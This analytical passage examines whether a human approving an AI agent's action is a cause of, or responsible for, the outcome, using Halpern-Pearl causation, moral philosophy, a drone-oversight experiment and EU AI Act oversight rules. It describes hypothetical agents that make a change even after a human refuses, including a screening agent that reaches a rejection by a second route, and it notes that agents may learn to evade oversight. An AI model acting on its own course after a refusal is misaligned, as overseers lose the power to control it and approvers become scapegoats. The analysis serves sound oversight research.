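| Refusal enforced | 98 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.96 |

The difference estimates the average effect of approving rather than refusing. For the first agent, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/100 + 0.97 × 0.03/100) = 0.01 ± 0.043,

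or roughly −0.03 to 0.05. The trial is therefore compatible with no average effect at all, and it rules out a large one. For the second agent, the interval runs from about 0.92 to 1.00.

An average effect measures type causality, while actual causation concerns a single run. In any run, approval might be needed for the update, might prevent an update that a refusal would have allowed, or might make no difference. The average effect is the share of runs in which approval is needed for the update minus the share in which it prevents the update.

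If we treat the table's percentages as exact, they limit these shares. Without enforcement, only 3 per cent of runs would have kept the old closing time after a refusal, so approval was needed for the update in at most 3 per cent. The share of runs in which it was needed must be 1 percentage point larger than the share in which it prevented an update, so it was needed in at least 1 per cent and prevented an update in at most 2 per cent. Approval is therefore a but-for cause of the update in between 1 and 3 per cent of runs, but we cannot tell from the trial which ones.

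The trial also cannot be used to choose between definitions of an actual cause. Halpern's modified definition, with a variable for each chain, counts the approval as a cause in every run where the first chain updates the record and the second stays idle, which could be 98 per cent of the approved runs. Under the but-for test, the share is at most about 3 per cent, and the trial data are consistent with both figures.

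A small average effect can hide large effects on individual requests. Suppose an agent does what the librarian says on half of its requests and the opposite on the rest. Her answer then decides every result, but its average effect is zero. This can happen on few of the first agent's requests in the table, because that agent nearly always updates the record after either answer.

The trial measures what happens after a refusal, so it provides more information about control than about actual causation. The estimated probability that the record stays unchanged after a refusal is 0.03 for the first agent and 0.98 for the second. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience requires a probability of 1, so even the second agent does not meet it. A trial of 100 refusals with no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The rate of changes after approval also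 matters, because an agent that never changed the record would obey every refusal but fail to enter new hours that a librarian had approved.

### Degrees of responsibility

One might hope to replace the yes-or-no verdict on the approval with a degree of responsibility. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the effect depends on the cause. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is six to five, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

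The degrees of responsibility below use the original Halpern-Pearl definition. In the model with R1 and R2, the witness holds R2 at its actual value, so k = 0 and the approval's degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. In the model with B1 and B2, the witness changes B2 from 0 to 1, so k = 1 and the approval's degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* adapts the measure to the modified definition. The degree is now 1/k, where k is the smallest possible sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number that the witness holds fixed. With R1 and R2, the cause is A alone and the witness holds R2 fixed, so k = 1 + 1 = 2. With B1 and B2, the approval and the absence of a block form a joint cause and the witness holds nothing fixed, so k = 2 + 0 = 2. The degree is 1/2 in both cases.

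| Measure | One variable for the route | R1 and R2 | B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, 2004 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Halpern, 2016 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two measures agree in the model with blocks but not in the model with a variable for each chain. They disagree because the 2004 measure counts only values that have to change, while the 2016 measure also counts values that we hold fixed.

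The 2004 result, which gives the approval a degree of responsibility of 1, is doubtful. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2, because the shattering depends on it once we suppose that Billy does not throw. But in the model that records whose rock hit, we could instead hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Her degree would then be 1, because we would not have to change anything that actually happened. They note that one may want to exclude this setting, because Billy's perfectly accurate throw would miss in it. If we exclude the matching setting for the library, the approval's degree falls from 1 to 0.

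The 2016 measure varies less between the two models, but it also gives Suzy's throw 1/2, so it does not distinguish her from the librarian. It still gives 1/2 if a refusal would have changed neither the end state nor anything else the librarian cared about. A degree of 1/2 therefore does not mean half the control over the closing time, and there is no reason to treat it as half the liability for a mistake. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and possible alternative actions, which moral judgments seem to need.

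### Responsibility for the inevitable

Moral philosophers have debated whether someone can be responsible for what would have happened anyway. Peter van Inwagen's *Ability and Responsibility* (1978) defends the principle that a person is responsible for a state of affairs only if she could have prevented it. In one example, which resembles a switch, Ryder cannot stop his runaway horse but can choose its road at a fork. He steers it towards Rome, hoping that it will injure some Romans, without knowing that every road leads there. Van Inwagen thinks Ryder is not responsible for the fact that a runaway horse passes through Rome. By the same principle, the librarian is not responsible for the fact that the record shows five o'clock.

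The principle looks too strong when a backup was ready to act. It would also excuse the trainee assassin for the fact that his victim is dead, since his supervisor would have fired if he had not. William Rowe argued in *Causing and Being Responsible for What Is Inevitable* (1989) that a person can cause something inevitable and be responsible for it.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to keep both judgments. They distinguish regulative control, which requires the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which does not. In one of their cases, a saboteur sets off an avalanche that destroys an enemy camp, but natural erosion would have set one off anyway. They think she can be responsible for the camp's destruction. To see whether an outcome was sensitive to what a person did, they hold fixed the process that actually led to it and ignore other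 events that would have started a new process.

Under this test, we disregard the supervisor's shot because firing it would start a new process. The victim's death then depends on the trainee. The engineer's train is already moving, so it would reach its destination by the other track without a new trigger. The test therefore supports different verdicts on the trainee and the engineer. The librarian is like the engineer if one running process carries out both chains, but like the trainee if a refusal starts a separate program.

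Sartorio, who proposed the asymmetry principle, also argued in *How to Be Responsible for Something without Causing It* (2004) that a person can be responsible for an outcome they did not cause. In her example, two employees must press separate buttons at the same time to prevent an explosion, and each independently decides not to. On her view, neither failure alone causes the explosion, because the other failure made it unavoidable. But the two failures together cause it, and each employee can be responsible because his failure is part of that cause.

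This suggests looking for responsibility among the other causes of the closing time, such as the decision to let the agent continue after a refusal. Somebody may be responsible for such a cause even if the approval affected only the route. If the librarian helped make that decision, she may be responsible for the closing time through her part in it, and her click on "approve" adds little to that responsibility.

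### Blame for approving

Suppose the five o'clock closing time was a mistake, and a resident who trusted the record arrives at half past four to find the door locked. The librarian approved the change without checking the rota. She can be to blame for approving carelessly even if a refusal would have made no difference, just as Ryder can be to blame for steering a horse at people he wanted to hurt. The debate about inevitable outcomes concerns only the separate question of whether she is responsible for the wrong closing time.

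Her knowledge matters to the first question. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame for an action as its expected degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the ten knows who it is. Only that marksman has any responsibility for the prisoner's death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

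Suppose the librarian was 90 per cent confident that the agent would stop if she refused. Her approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the agent would stop and, in the model with blocks, 1/2 if it would go on. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. If she was 90 per cent confident that the agent would go on, her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. The result depends on what she believed the agent would do, not on what it would have done. This fits the idea that someone who thinks she is deciding the matter has more reason to be careful. Chockler and Halpern add that what a person should have known may matter more than what she believed.

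### Overseers with one option

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people judge their own responsibility when they have little choice. The analysis covered 274 people who monitored a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out some of the actions, so that different groups could select six, four, two or one. Afterwards, participants rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

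Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those in every other group (overall H = 98.87, p < .001). The groups with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one action also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their choice and the crash. But they made the best decisions, because the AI had removed every unsuitable action in the trials that counted towards accuracy.

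The paper is less clear about whether people shifted responsibility to the machine. Its abstract says that judgments about the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions, but its results section reports a significant effect (H = 11.35, p < .01) and a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, where none of the options can resolve the situation. The result of their last trial strengthens this warning. Every action in that trial led to a drone crash, but participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. The ratings came after nine trials in which choices did matter, so they may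 reflect the whole session. But they suggest that people can feel responsible because they had options, even if no option would have changed the result.

The librarian has two buttons, but both lead to the same closing time. She may well feel responsible for that time, but the feeling would not show that she had any power over it.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, an overseer must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review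 reported in July 2026 that the EU's Omnibus had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, while one that maintains a library's opening hours hardly would. Suppose a screening agent asks a recruiter to approve an applicant's rejection and, if she refuses, ranks the applicant too low for an interview. The applicant gets no interview either way, so the recruiter's refusal does not override the output in any useful sense. She may still have other powers, such as reinstating the applicant or stopping the agent, so an ineffective refusal does not by itself prove a breach. But the organisation could not cite the approval request as its evidence of effective oversight.

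Baum and Laux contrast this duty with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". People commonly read that wording as requiring a human in the loop, and a perfunctory approval could appear to satisfy it. Baum and Laux think the AI Act requires more, because an overseer has to be prepared and in a position to intervene. Nannini and colleagues list evasion of oversight, which an agent might learn through reinforcement learning, among the compliance problems particular to agents. As of early 2026, they found no guidance from the EU's AI Office that specifically addressed agents.

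Approvers who cannot change a decision may still be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and Faas and colleagues speak of scapegoats. An approval log makes it easy to blame the recruiter, because it records her name and when she clicked but not what would have happened if she had refused. An investigator who adds that her approval was a cause, or had a degree of responsibility of 1, may seem to have shown that she is to blame.

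To judge it fairly, the investigator would need to know what a refusal would have done, whether the recruiter knew this, and who set things up that way. Baum and colleagues argue that people who set an agent's rules in advance can be answerable for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If an agent reaches the same rejection after a refusal, whoever gave it the second route and left it open had that opportunity.
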